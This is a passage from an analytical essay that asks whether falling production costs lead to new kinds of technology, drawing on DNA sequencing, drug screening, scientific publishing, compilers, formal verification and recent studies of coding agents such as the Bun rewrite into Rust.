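David's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss coding agents because of companies' results with them in 2025 and 2026, but it gives no reason to expect a boom, since technologies that never pay off also have disappointing early results. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for. If software is following the same path, some firms should already be reorganising their work around it and pulling ahead of firms that have only bought the tools.

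### DNA sequencing

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters in DNA. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost the laboratories it funds about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, a fall of more than 180,000-fold. The steepest fall began in 2008, when the laboratories switched to machines that read millions of short fragments at once. The cost fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to about $10,000 in mid-2011. These figures leave out most of the cost of analysing the results, which fell much less.

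The number of genomes sequenced grew just as dramatically. Scientists published the first drafts of the human genome in 2001. By 2023, UK Biobank, a British medical research project, had released the genomes of nearly half a million volunteers.

The prenatal blood test is an unusually clear example of quantity turning into a new ability. In 1997 Dennis Lo and his colleagues reported that a pregnant woman's blood contains loose fragments of DNA from the fetus. A fetus with Down's syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If fetal fragments make up 10% of the loose DNA in the mother's blood, her blood contains 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05 times the normal number of fragments from that chromosome.

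A 5% difference cannot be detected in a small sample, because random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count. Among 100 fragments, chance easily adds or removes 10. For the extra 5% to be three times the random variation, the laboratory needs about 3,600 fragments from chromosome 21. Only about 1.3% of all fragments come from there, so it has to read nearly 300,000 in total, and in practice laboratories read millions to allow for other errors. At 2001 prices, this was far too expensive for a routine test. Two research teams showed in 2008 that the method worked, and American doctors could order the test from 2011. A positive result still needs confirming, usually with a sample taken from the womb, but far fewer women now need that procedure, which carries a small risk of miscarriage.

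Studying ancient DNA also depends on reading in bulk, since most of the DNA in an old bone comes from microbes that moved in after death. Microbes supplied more than 95% of the DNA in the bones that Svante Pääbo's team used for its 2010 draft of the Neanderthal genome, so the team had to read more than 20 fragments for each useful one. In the same year, the team used DNA from a finger bone found in Siberia to discover the Denisovans, a group of ancient humans that nobody had recognized from the shape of their bones.

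Cheap sequencing also changed the study of microbes. Biologists used to grow a microbe in the laboratory before studying it, but most kinds don't grow there. Biologists can now read all the DNA in a spoonful of mud and use software to work out which fragments belong together. In 2015 this method revealed the Lokiarchaeota, microbes from the Arctic seabed that are among the closest known relatives of the cells of animals and plants. A Japanese team spent more than ten years getting a related microbe to grow in the laboratory.

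All three uses also needed other advances, including clean rooms, a reference genome to compare fragments with, and a lot of software. The number of new medicines has not grown in the same way. But the low price contributed more here than in the other cases, because biologists had wanted to do these things for years and could not afford to.

### What do four successes prove?

These four cases are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often cheaper production leads to something new. History is long enough to supply four good examples even if it happens only one time in a hundred. A fair test would start with a list of everything that became much cheaper, regardless of what happened next, but nobody seems to have made one.

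Comparisons within a case are more informative. Dittmar and Queiró found that the effects of cheap books varied greatly. Presses were much the same in ports and inland, and in religious and technical publishing, so the differences in effect must come from what people did with the books.

The technologies also got cheaper at very different speeds. The table compares each technology's average yearly fall in price with how long it took for something new to follow. The end dates are debatable, especially for books, because historians dispute whether print was responsible for what followed.

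| | Average fall in price per year | Wait for a new kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 2.4%, for over a century | About 90 years, from the press to Copernicus's theory in 1543 |
| Steel rails (US) | 7%, 1867–1898 | 29 years, from Bessemer's process to the Home Insurance Building |
| Transistors | 28%, 1958–2023 | 28 years, from the first transistor to the Altair |
| Sequencing a human genome | 44%, 2001–2022 | 9 years, from the start of the cost series to the Neanderthal genome |

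A faster fall in price did not reliably shorten the wait for new kinds of technology. Transistors became cheaper far more quickly than steel did, but personal computers took about as long to arrive as tall steel frames. The wait was short for sequencing mainly because biologists already knew what they would do with it. This suggests that software tools people already want will appear quickly, while those that require a new idea of what a program is for could take decades.

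The effect of low prices is also hard to separate from the effect of the inventions that came with them. Sometimes the causation runs backwards, since graphics chips became cheap and powerful partly because so many people bought them for games. The claim that a low price alone created new technology is strongest for the prenatal test and weakest for early modern science.

In every case, the cheap good was an input that other people used to make or discover something. Steel went into frames, transistors into computers, and DNA sequences into research. Books were an input for merchants and astronomers but more of a finished product for people who read them for devotion or pleasure, which may be why books on only some subjects predicted growth. Some software is also an input, such as the packages that programmers reuse or the program that controls a laboratory instrument, while other software,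 such as a to-do app, is a finished product.

A less encouraging difference is that Gutenberg made books cheaper to copy but no faster to write, while coding agents make new programs cheaper to write. Software has cost almost nothing to copy for decades. The nearest equivalent to coding agents in Gutenberg's time would have been a machine that wrote books, and we can learn little from the history of the press about what such a machine would have done.

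Steel frames, chips and prenatal tests also depended on huge numbers of nearly identical units that worked together or could be counted together. Separate programs do not combine like this unless someone designs them to, and they must also be reliable. If a system needs all 1,000 of its parts and each independently has a 99.9% chance of working, the system works only 37% of the time. Transistors became useful by the billion because manufacturers reduced failures as well as costs. Large systems made of cheap code will need a similar improvement in testing.

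The closest parallel to cheap software is probably DNA sequencing, where a known task had been too expensive. A scientist may know exactly which calculation would settle a question but have no programmer to write the code for it. Cheap code could make such work possible almost immediately if the program is the only thing missing.

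## When did cheap production bring mostly more of the same?

Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies became vastly better at making and testing chemicals, yet they produced far fewer medicines per dollar of research. Scientific publishing may be a second case. Researchers publish far more papers than they used to, though it is disputed whether a smaller share of them break new ground. These cases, like the successes, were hand-picked, so they can't show how often cheap production brings mostly more of the same, but they can help us find out what went wrong.

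### Many more compounds, no more drugs

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a particular protein and change what it does. Chemists used to make candidate drugs one at a time. Combinatorial chemistry, which spread in the 1980s and 1990s, makes them in bulk by joining sets of building blocks in every possible combination. A molecule with three positions and 20 possible blocks for each gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 compounds. High-throughput screening then tests compounds in bulk. A robot puts each one in its own well with the target protein, and a detector records which ones have an effect.

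*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and that high-throughput screening has cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein by 90% since the mid-1990s.

Over the same period, research produced fewer drugs for the money. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that a billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced only about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. The figure counts drugs that America's regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved, and it halved roughly every nine years. In 2012 Scannell and three colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that computer chips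 keep getting better. The number of new drugs did not fall. The FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while companies spent more and more on each one.

Screening can't have started the decline, which began decades before bulk screening. Surprisingly, though, an 800-fold improvement in one step of the process did not visibly slow the decline.

Scannell and his colleagues gave four main explanations in 2012, and only one of them is about screening. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to improve on every old one, and old drugs become very cheap when their patents expire. Generic versions often settle at around 10% of the original price, and they now fill more than 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Another antibiotic or antidepressant is therefore hard to sell, even if it is no harder to discover. The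 second explanation is that regulators tighten their rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them again. The third is that companies that had earned good returns from research kept adding staff and projects without much regard to cost. The fourth is that the industry overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a candidate's chances in patients.

The first three would have raised costs even if screening had worked perfectly, and without screening the decline might have been worse. So we can't conclude from this history that making more candidates was useless. A reason to think it did little good comes from how companies chose among them.

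### A better test or more candidates?

Scannell and Bosley model the choice using ρ from the selection formula, which they call predictive validity. In their case, it is the correlation between how well a candidate does in a laboratory test and how well it would do in patients. The company takes forward only candidates that score above a threshold, and testing more candidates lets it set that threshold higher.

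The following table applies their equations to a case where one candidate in 100 would really work. It shows the chance that a candidate the company accepts would really work.

| Correlation between test and patients (ρ) | Accept the top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 93% | over 99% |

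With a very poor test, testing a hundred times as many candidates achieves almost nothing, because the company is mostly selecting molecules that happen to do well in the test. With a very good test, the same increase turns an even chance of success into near certainty. In the middle of the table, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley find that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in ρ can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number tested. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to detect it.

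Adding more tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, a single test whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with outcomes in patients finds one real success for every 14 candidates. Two tests in a row at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70. In both cases, the successes come mixed with more failures than they do with the single test. A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with what happens in patients.

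Scannell and Bosley also suggest why tests might have got worse on average. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to good drugs, which are now cheap generics. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests predict poorly. A bad test can stay in use for decades because it never leads to the cure that would make it unnecessary. Earlier researchers often tried new drugs on patients with much less preparation. This was slow and, by today's standards, often unethical, but the results came from humans rather than animals.

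This is a hypothesis. Nobody can measure a test's predictive validity precisely, because that would mean giving patients many drugs that had failed in the laboratory. So the arithmetic is better supported than the historical claim, since nobody has shown that average validity fell enough to explain Eroom's law.

Mass screening can work when the test is good. Maraviroc, an HIV drug the FDA approved in 2007, started from a compound Pfizer found by screening its collection. Pfizer had unusually good reason to trust its target, the protein CCR5, because people who inherit two broken copies of its gene rarely catch the common form of HIV.

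### Drug productivity since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. Drug approvals have roughly doubled since then, though they vary a lot from year to year, and drugs per dollar have risen modestly. Scannell points out that this rise is small compared with the earlier hundredfold fall, and that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

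He attributes the improvement to better tests. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model with the same fault. Cheap DNA sequencing made this much easier. Genetics has helped less with common diseases, which usually have many causes. Better tests are probably not the whole explanation, since American law gives drugs for rare diseases extra protection from competitors and insurers often pay very high prices for them. But the industry had already had more compounds for over ten years before the improvement, which makes it less likely that a shortage of compounds was the problem.

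Companies still spend heavily on compounds, and Scannell thinks patents are one reason. A company can patent a new molecule and keep the profits. But if it develops a better model of a disease and uses it to prove that a treatment works in people, competitors can target the same mechanism without paying for the model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on laboratory and animal tests that, he writes, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

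### When a field publishes too much to read

The number of scientific papers grew mainly because there were more scientists, with more money and more pressure to publish, rather than because papers became cheap in the way that compounds did. Papers are still a useful comparison because people have to read them, and each reader has no more time than before.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they measured how unequally papers shared the citations. They also took the 50 most-cited papers and calculated the correlation between their ranking that year and their ranking in another year. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed.

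When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers were less likely ever to become highly cited, and the few that did were not ones that gained readers slowly.

The proposed explanation is that researchers have too many papers to read. A researcher who faces a few hundred new papers a year can judge many on their merits, but one who faces tens of thousands has to take shortcuts, and the easiest is to see how a paper relates to work everyone already knows. Authors respond by tying their papers to that work, since otherwise they struggle to get published, read or cited. An unfamiliar idea might once have spread from one group of readers to the next, but now too many other papers arrive before it can.

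This account is plausible, but the data don't prove it. In their supplement, Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out the passage of time as the real cause. Researchers in a young field try many approaches until they find a fruitful one, and then the field grows and they keep citing the work that made it grow. In that case, a stable list of famous papers would be a sign of success. Citations are also an imperfect guide to ideas, since scientists often stop citing a discovery once everyone takes it for granted.

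A blog post responding to the paper bears directly on software. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for new tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can check. Its examples are the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, which both spread quickly through very crowded fields. Anyone could try these tools and see that they worked, without waiting for experts to be persuaded.

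### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) bases the claim in its title on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Its measure of disruption, the CD index, assumes that if a paper changes its field, later authors will cite it and stop citing the work it was based on, but will cite both if it only adds to that work.

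For each paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that in the five years after a paper appears, six papers cite it alone, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references. The paper's score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Park and his co-authors found that the average score had fallen steeply over several decades. They presented this as a puzzle, since accumulated knowledge ought to make major advances easier.

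In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found a serious problem with this. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. The data included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. Park and his co-authors did not see these scores in their charts because a bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values, but their averages included them.

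Holst and colleagues looked up the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents, randomly sampled from those with a perfect score and no listed references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such errors were more common in older records, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappears for papers and is much smaller for patents. The decline also appears in a simulation that shuffles citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references, which suggests that it has little to do with what scientists were discovering.

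Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when the faulty records are left out. They had also reported that the vocabulary of titles and abstracts has become less varied, a finding that doesn't depend on reference lists. But a smaller decline is much less striking, and the original figures are not reliable evidence that science has run out of new ideas.

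According to Science Media Centre Spain's (2023) summary, the original study found that disruptive work had become a smaller share of the total, but its absolute amount had stayed about the same. This claim is weaker but matters more here. If it is true, the extra papers neither crowded out breakthroughs nor brought more of them, as the abundance objection would predict. However, the same faulty records affect this count too.

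### Scientists who use AI

AI has since made some kinds of research much quicker. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI users who began as junior researchers led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

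Hao and his co-authors compared the range of topics using software that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space. They then drew batches of papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so they shared a popular source without forming the dense network of citations that usually marks a new field.

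The most likely reason is the availability of data. AI use was heaviest on topics with plenty of data and seemed almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding. Machine learning needs thousands of examples, so scientists who use it tend to leave out questions with few or none, such as how a natural phenomenon first arose.

The career figures probably overstate what AI does for a scientist, since able and well-funded people may be quicker to adopt new tools. The advantage persists among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence concerns older machine learning, and they examine large language models only in a preliminary way.

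The finding about topics is also easy to overstate. AI papers covered a spread of topics 5% smaller than other papers did, which is a modest difference. Science as a whole would cover fewer topics only if scientists had abandoned other subjects to write the AI papers, and that can't have happened much yet, because fewer than one paper in 100 uses AI. The study does support the idea that a tool for analysing data draws people to subjects where data already exist. Collecting new kinds of data remains as slow as it was.

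### The step that did not get cheaper

Drug companies made compounds hundreds of times faster, but still had to find out whether the compounds would help sick people. Scientists wrote more papers than their colleagues could read. In both cases, production became easier, but the capacity for the later step that determined success grew slowly or not at all. The company that doubled its engineers' merged pull requests had a mild version of the same problem, because each human reviewer's load also doubled.

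Money does not automatically move to the neglected step. A drug company profits from a molecule more easily than from a better test, and a scientist gets more credit for writing a paper than for carefully reading someone else's. The measures managers use can make this worse. Scannell and Bosley note that a laboratory can easily count the compounds it has screened and report the number to senior managers, whereas the value of a test is an educated guess. Lines of code and merged changes are just as easy to count.

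The drug case is better evidence for this than the papers are. The outcome, a new medicine that works, is clear, and there is a precise explanation of why more drug candidates helped so little. For papers, nobody has a good independent measure of how much researchers discovered.

### Testing programs and testing drugs

Some software can avoid this problem. A sorting program either puts a list in order or doesn't, and a computer can check millions of cases in seconds. Mathematicians can check exactly whether a new method of multiplying matrices is correct, and programmers can time it to see whether it is faster. In these cases the test measures almost exactly what the programmer wants, so ρ is close to 1 and the bottom row of the table applies. An AI system can generate thousands of versions, discard nearly all of them, and keep a real improvement.

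Other software is much more like a drug, in that it can pass every test its developers thought of and still fail for a reason no test covered. Automated tests can show that a hospital's scheduling program doesn't crash or book two patients into one bed, but not whether nurses will find it useful on a difficult night. A simulation of a new aircraft wing may run without errors and still model the airflow incorrectly. If the same AI model writes both the program and the tests, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes and so add little evidence that it works.

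Even so, most programs are far easier to test than most drugs. A clinical trial takes years, and a drug that fails is usually abandoned. A company can give a new program to 50 users on Monday, see what they struggle with and change it by Friday. This kind of testing has a high ρ because real users try the actual program, and an agent that fixes problems quickly makes each round cheaper. The agent doesn't lower the cost of the users' time, though, and companies can't try unfinished programs on real people when those programs control medical devices or power stations.

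The drug industry's experience also suggests that the easy gains could come first. Researchers found treatments for the diseases that had good tests, which left the diseases that lacked them. Coding agents may likewise make rapid progress on compilers, sorting routines and other software with a clear right answer, but much slower progress on software that is hard to judge. Their early progress would then be a poor guide to how quickly the hard-to-judge software will improve.

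## Does cheaper programming make new kinds of software possible?

Programming has become much cheaper before, and one of the largest falls in cost came with the compiler, a program that translates instructions people can read into ones a machine can carry out. Before 1954, nearly all programmers wrote the machine's own instructions or something very close to them. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging made up three quarters of the total cost.

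### What compilers changed

FORTRAN let an engineer write a formula much as it would appear in a textbook. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer found and fixed one mistake, and estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a sixfold saving in time, but Backus and his colleagues warn that one example chosen by a system's makers is a poor measure of its usefulness.

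Some early claims for FORTRAN resemble claims made today. In a 1954 report, its developers wrote that it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a line Backus quoted in a 1978 conference talk (*Transcript of Presentation*). Most programmers didn't believe that a machine could write efficient code, because earlier systems had slowed programs down by a factor of five or ten. But FORTRAN's code was efficient, and they quickly changed their minds. By autumn 1958, about 18 months after its release, it was producing more than half of the instructions for IBM's 704 computers.

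FORTRAN does not obviously pass the first part of the test for a qualitative advance, since enough people writing machine code by hand could have produced any program that its compiler did. But besides increasing the number of programs, compilers let scientists and engineers write their own, which was one of Backus's aims. Compilers also separated programs from particular machines, although this was not one of his aims, and his team had no idea that other manufacturers' computers would run almost the same language. In 1973 the makers of the Unix operating system rewrote it in C, a compiled language, and within a few years programmers had moved it to a different make of computer. Writing more machine code would not have helped with this, because each design of computer had its own instructions.

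On those grounds compilers pass both parts of the test, because almost all later software builds on them. But the invention came before cheap programming, and IBM's team spent 18 person-years writing the FORTRAN compiler in the old, expensive way. FORTRAN is therefore good evidence that a new tool can make programming cheap, but weaker evidence that cheap programming leads to new tools.

### Code that nobody has to write again

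FORTRAN II, released in 1958, let programmers compile subroutines (self-contained pieces of a program) separately and join them later. *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026) credits this feature with the growth of shared scientific libraries in the 1960s, since a scientist could now give a colleague one routine without the whole program around it. The essay overstates the feature's role when it says the libraries depended entirely on it. Backus describes systems from 1954 that already fetched subroutines from a library, so FORTRAN II only made sharing easier.

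Open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, extended this sharing to the whole world. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated what it would cost to replace the open-source code that companies use. Writing all of it once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of whatever it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much, and companies would have to spend about 3.5 times what they now spend on software.

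These figures measure how much work sharing saves, but they are a poor guide to what the code made possible. Many companies would do without a program rather than pay to write it, so $8.8 trillion overstates what they would lose. And if agents cut the cost of writing a package by 90%, its estimated value would also fall by 90%, even though the package would be just as useful as before.

The study also found that about 5% of the developers produced 96% of the $8.8 trillion. In terms of recipes and ingredients, a fairly small number of people made the ingredients that everyone else uses.

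Those ingredients let one person attempt more. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, before AI could help much. Bun is a tool for running programs written in the web language JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that it contains the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, Google's encryption library and a database called SQLite. Without them, he would have had to write a browser engine first. Still, Bun does a job that an older tool, Node.js, already did.

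Agents could make this kind of sharing less common, because a developer can now ask for a private version of a library instead of relying on strangers' code. Private versions have advantages, but they lose a benefit of sharing that the replacement cost doesn't include. When one company finds a mistake in a shared library, the maintainers can fix it for everyone, whereas 10,000 companies with their own versions have to find their mistakes separately.

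### Brooks and the part that is hard

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, divided programming into two kinds of work. The essential work is deciding precisely what a program must do, designing how its parts fit together, and testing whether the design is right. The accidental work is expressing that design in a programming language, on a machine with limited speed and memory. ("Accidental" here means incidental, not unlucky.)

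Brooks thought that languages such as FORTRAN had raised productivity at least fivefold, more than anything else had, by removing accidental work. Further gains of this kind are limited by how much accidental work remains. By Amdahl's law, if it takes up half of all effort, eliminating it only doubles output per programmer. A tenfold gain is possible only if it takes up at least nine tenths, and Brooks didn't believe that so much was left. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

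Brooks assumes that the tool does only accidental work, but coding agents also suggest designs, choose libraries, and write and run tests. Suppose that half of the original effort was accidental, and that an agent does all of it along with four fifths of the essential half. People then do a tenth of the original work, which is a tenfold gain. So Brooks's limit does not apply to agents in the form he gave it, and the gain depends on how much of the essential work they can do well.

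*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, gives reasons to expect that part to be slow. Much of what a developer knows isn't written down, such as why colleagues rejected the obvious design in a meeting, or how long customers will wait for a page to load. An agent that lacks this knowledge has to guess, because asking about everything would make it too slow to be useful. The essay acknowledges that agents might learn much of it by reading a company's messages and the full history of its code.

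Some essential knowledge doesn't exist until people try the program. The essay points out that a company that develops software 1,000 times as fast still gets feedback from customers at the usual speed. In 1986, Brooks similarly recommended building quick prototypes because clients can't specify a program completely before they have used a version of it. Agents make prototypes very cheap to build, so they help with the essential work as well.

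### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun later provided a test of how much agents can speed up accidental work. It was written in Zig, a language in which the programmer has to specify when each piece of memory is released. Mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust programs release most memory automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to move it to Rust.

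Rewrites of that size have a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that a rewrite estimated at nine months typically takes 18 or more, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. Sumner says his team would never have spent the year.

In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude Code, running up to 64 copies of the AI model at once. One copy translated each file. Two others saw only the resulting changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to look for errors. Another applied the corrections. When mistakes kept recurring, Sumner changed the copies' instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

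Sumner estimates that this took less than a sixtieth of the engineers' time, a far larger gain than the tenfold one Brooks ruled out. But almost all of the work was accidental in Brooks's sense, because the old program already showed in every detail what the new one had to do. Bun also had tests that made more than a million checks, and because they were written in a third language, they worked on the new version without being rewritten. Someone starting an original program of half a million lines has neither an existing version to copy nor a finished set of tests.

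The effects on users were useful but modest. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks. In a test that assembled the same project 2,000 times, memory use reached 6,745 megabytes in the old version and 609 in the new one. The port also introduced 19 known faults, since fixed. Several came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, and Bun's tests had missed them.

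Claude Code runs on Bun and switched to the Rust version in June. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed", which was what he wanted. Willison (2026) used file names inside Claude Code to confirm that it contained the Rust version, though Bun had not put that version into a full release by 19 July. Most of the other figures are Sumner's own. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used.

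The new Bun is a sounder copy of the old one, so it fails the first part of the test. But its developers can now reverse a decision that used to be permanent. Programmers have kept many old systems in outdated languages because rewriting them was too expensive or too risky. Rewriting may now be affordable and safe enough for systems with good test suites.

### Programs with a proof

Rust's compiler can be thought of as checking a small proof that certain memory errors can't occur in a program. (About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks where the programmer is responsible for ruling out some of these errors.) Formal verification extends the idea to what the program does. Programmers write a specification in mathematical language and prove that the code always follows it, and a separate program checks every step of the proof.

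The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what the specification says for every possible input. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes or writes outside the memory it should be using. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of machine-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program.

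The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including building tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. Each line of C therefore required 23 lines of proof and roughly half a day's work. At the same rate, verifying the old version of Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years. Klein and his colleagues expected a second kernel like seL4 to need only six person-years of proof, but even that is far too much for most software.

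Writing proofs is a promising job for AI because a proof checker rejects every faulty attempt. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, which automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the steps. Most of the problems were small, and models have improved a great deal since.

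In a larger example from February 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reported in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that his colleague Kim Morrison had used Claude to write a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, with little human guidance. Claude also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. Zlib is real, very widely used software, but its main requirement fits in one sentence, and few programs are so easy to specify. The most abstract specification of seL4 alone was about 4,900 lines, more than half as long as the C code.

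One reason to consider routine proof a qualitative advance is that no amount of testing can replace it. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. There is also practical evidence that proof makes a difference. When researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs, every compiler they tried produced some wrong code, including CompCert, whose main parts have been proved correct. But CompCert's errors were in the unproved parts, and about six years of processor time spent testing a later development version found no wrong code.

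Proof therefore passes the first part of the test, but it already did in 2009. AI would make an existing technology cheap, much as new machines did for DNA sequencing, and whether proof passes the second part depends on what people then build. One candidate is software that safely accepts code from strangers. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that a program's supplier send a proof with it, which the recipient's computer could check before running the program. A phone could then install an unknown program after checking a proof that the program will never read the owner's messages. Today people rely on the supplier's reputation or an app store's review, and more reviewers would make mistakes rarer but could not rule them out.

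This is the best candidate for a new kind of software that cheap programming could bring about, but it is still a forecast. Somebody also still has to do the essential work of specifying what "never read the owner's messages" means, because a proof based on a careless specification guarantees the wrong thing.

### Unlimited developer time

*Coding Intelligence Asymptotics* (2025), an essay on the website fi-le.net, predicts that programs would become enormously longer if developer time were unlimited. When something goes wrong, a skilled developer can often run a check that rules out half of the remaining code, so the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the program's length. A program of a million lines needs about 20 checks and a program of a billion lines about 30, so a little more effort allows a vastly longer program.

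This holds for finding one known fault, but longer programs also have more faults. If the number of faults per thousand lines stays the same, the billion-line program has 1,000 times as many, and each takes 1.5 times as many checks to find, so finding them all takes 1,500 times the work. Developers also have to notice that a fault exists before they can search for it, and it is hard to devise a check that rules out half the code when the fault comes from an interaction between two distant parts.

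The essay's predictions about tools are more interesting. Teams mostly use the languages they already know. The essay predicts that with unlimited time they would first switch to whatever language suited the job best, then build new tools for it, and finally write the best possible machine code directly, reversing the move to higher-level languages that FORTRAN brought about. It also mentions work that people avoid because it is slow or unpleasant, such as programming chips with reconfigurable circuits. Software of this kind could do things that ordinary programs are too slow for. This is a reasonable guess, but the essay gives no examples of anyone using agents for such work.

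The essay also predicts that developers would write all their software from scratch and prove that it meets its specification. It concludes that the hardest part may be specifying the right thing, much as Brooks said in 1986. It warns that what happens with unlimited developer time may be a poor guide to what happens with the amounts we have now.

### What the code costs later

Length and complexity still seem to cause trouble in current projects. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that started using agents with similar projects that had not. In the 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In another 117 projects, which had already used AI tools inside their code editors, neither measure rose noticeably on average.

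In both groups, code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by roughly 39%, and warnings from automatic checking tools rose by about 18%. The second group's rise in warnings was not statistically significant. Its code complexity was also unusually high two months before agents arrived, so agents can't have caused all of the difference.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed lines written by coding agents about as often as lines written by people. But agents' lines needed correcting at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Serious security warnings were also 51% more frequent per line in agents' code.

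The difference of 1.3 lines in every hundred is small compared with the time that agents save in writing code, but it applies to more code. A team that writes twice as many lines and corrects them at a 49% higher rate will make about three times as many corrections. Agents already make nearly half of the bug fixes to their own lines. People make the rest, and Xia and Miller found that people spent more of their commits on corrections as agents' share of a project's code grew.

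Projects differed widely, and those that merged more changes without review tended to have more trouble with agents' code. Careful review may prevent the problem, or careful teams may do many things better. Some of the code labeled human probably came from AI too, which would make the real gap between agents and people larger than the measured one.

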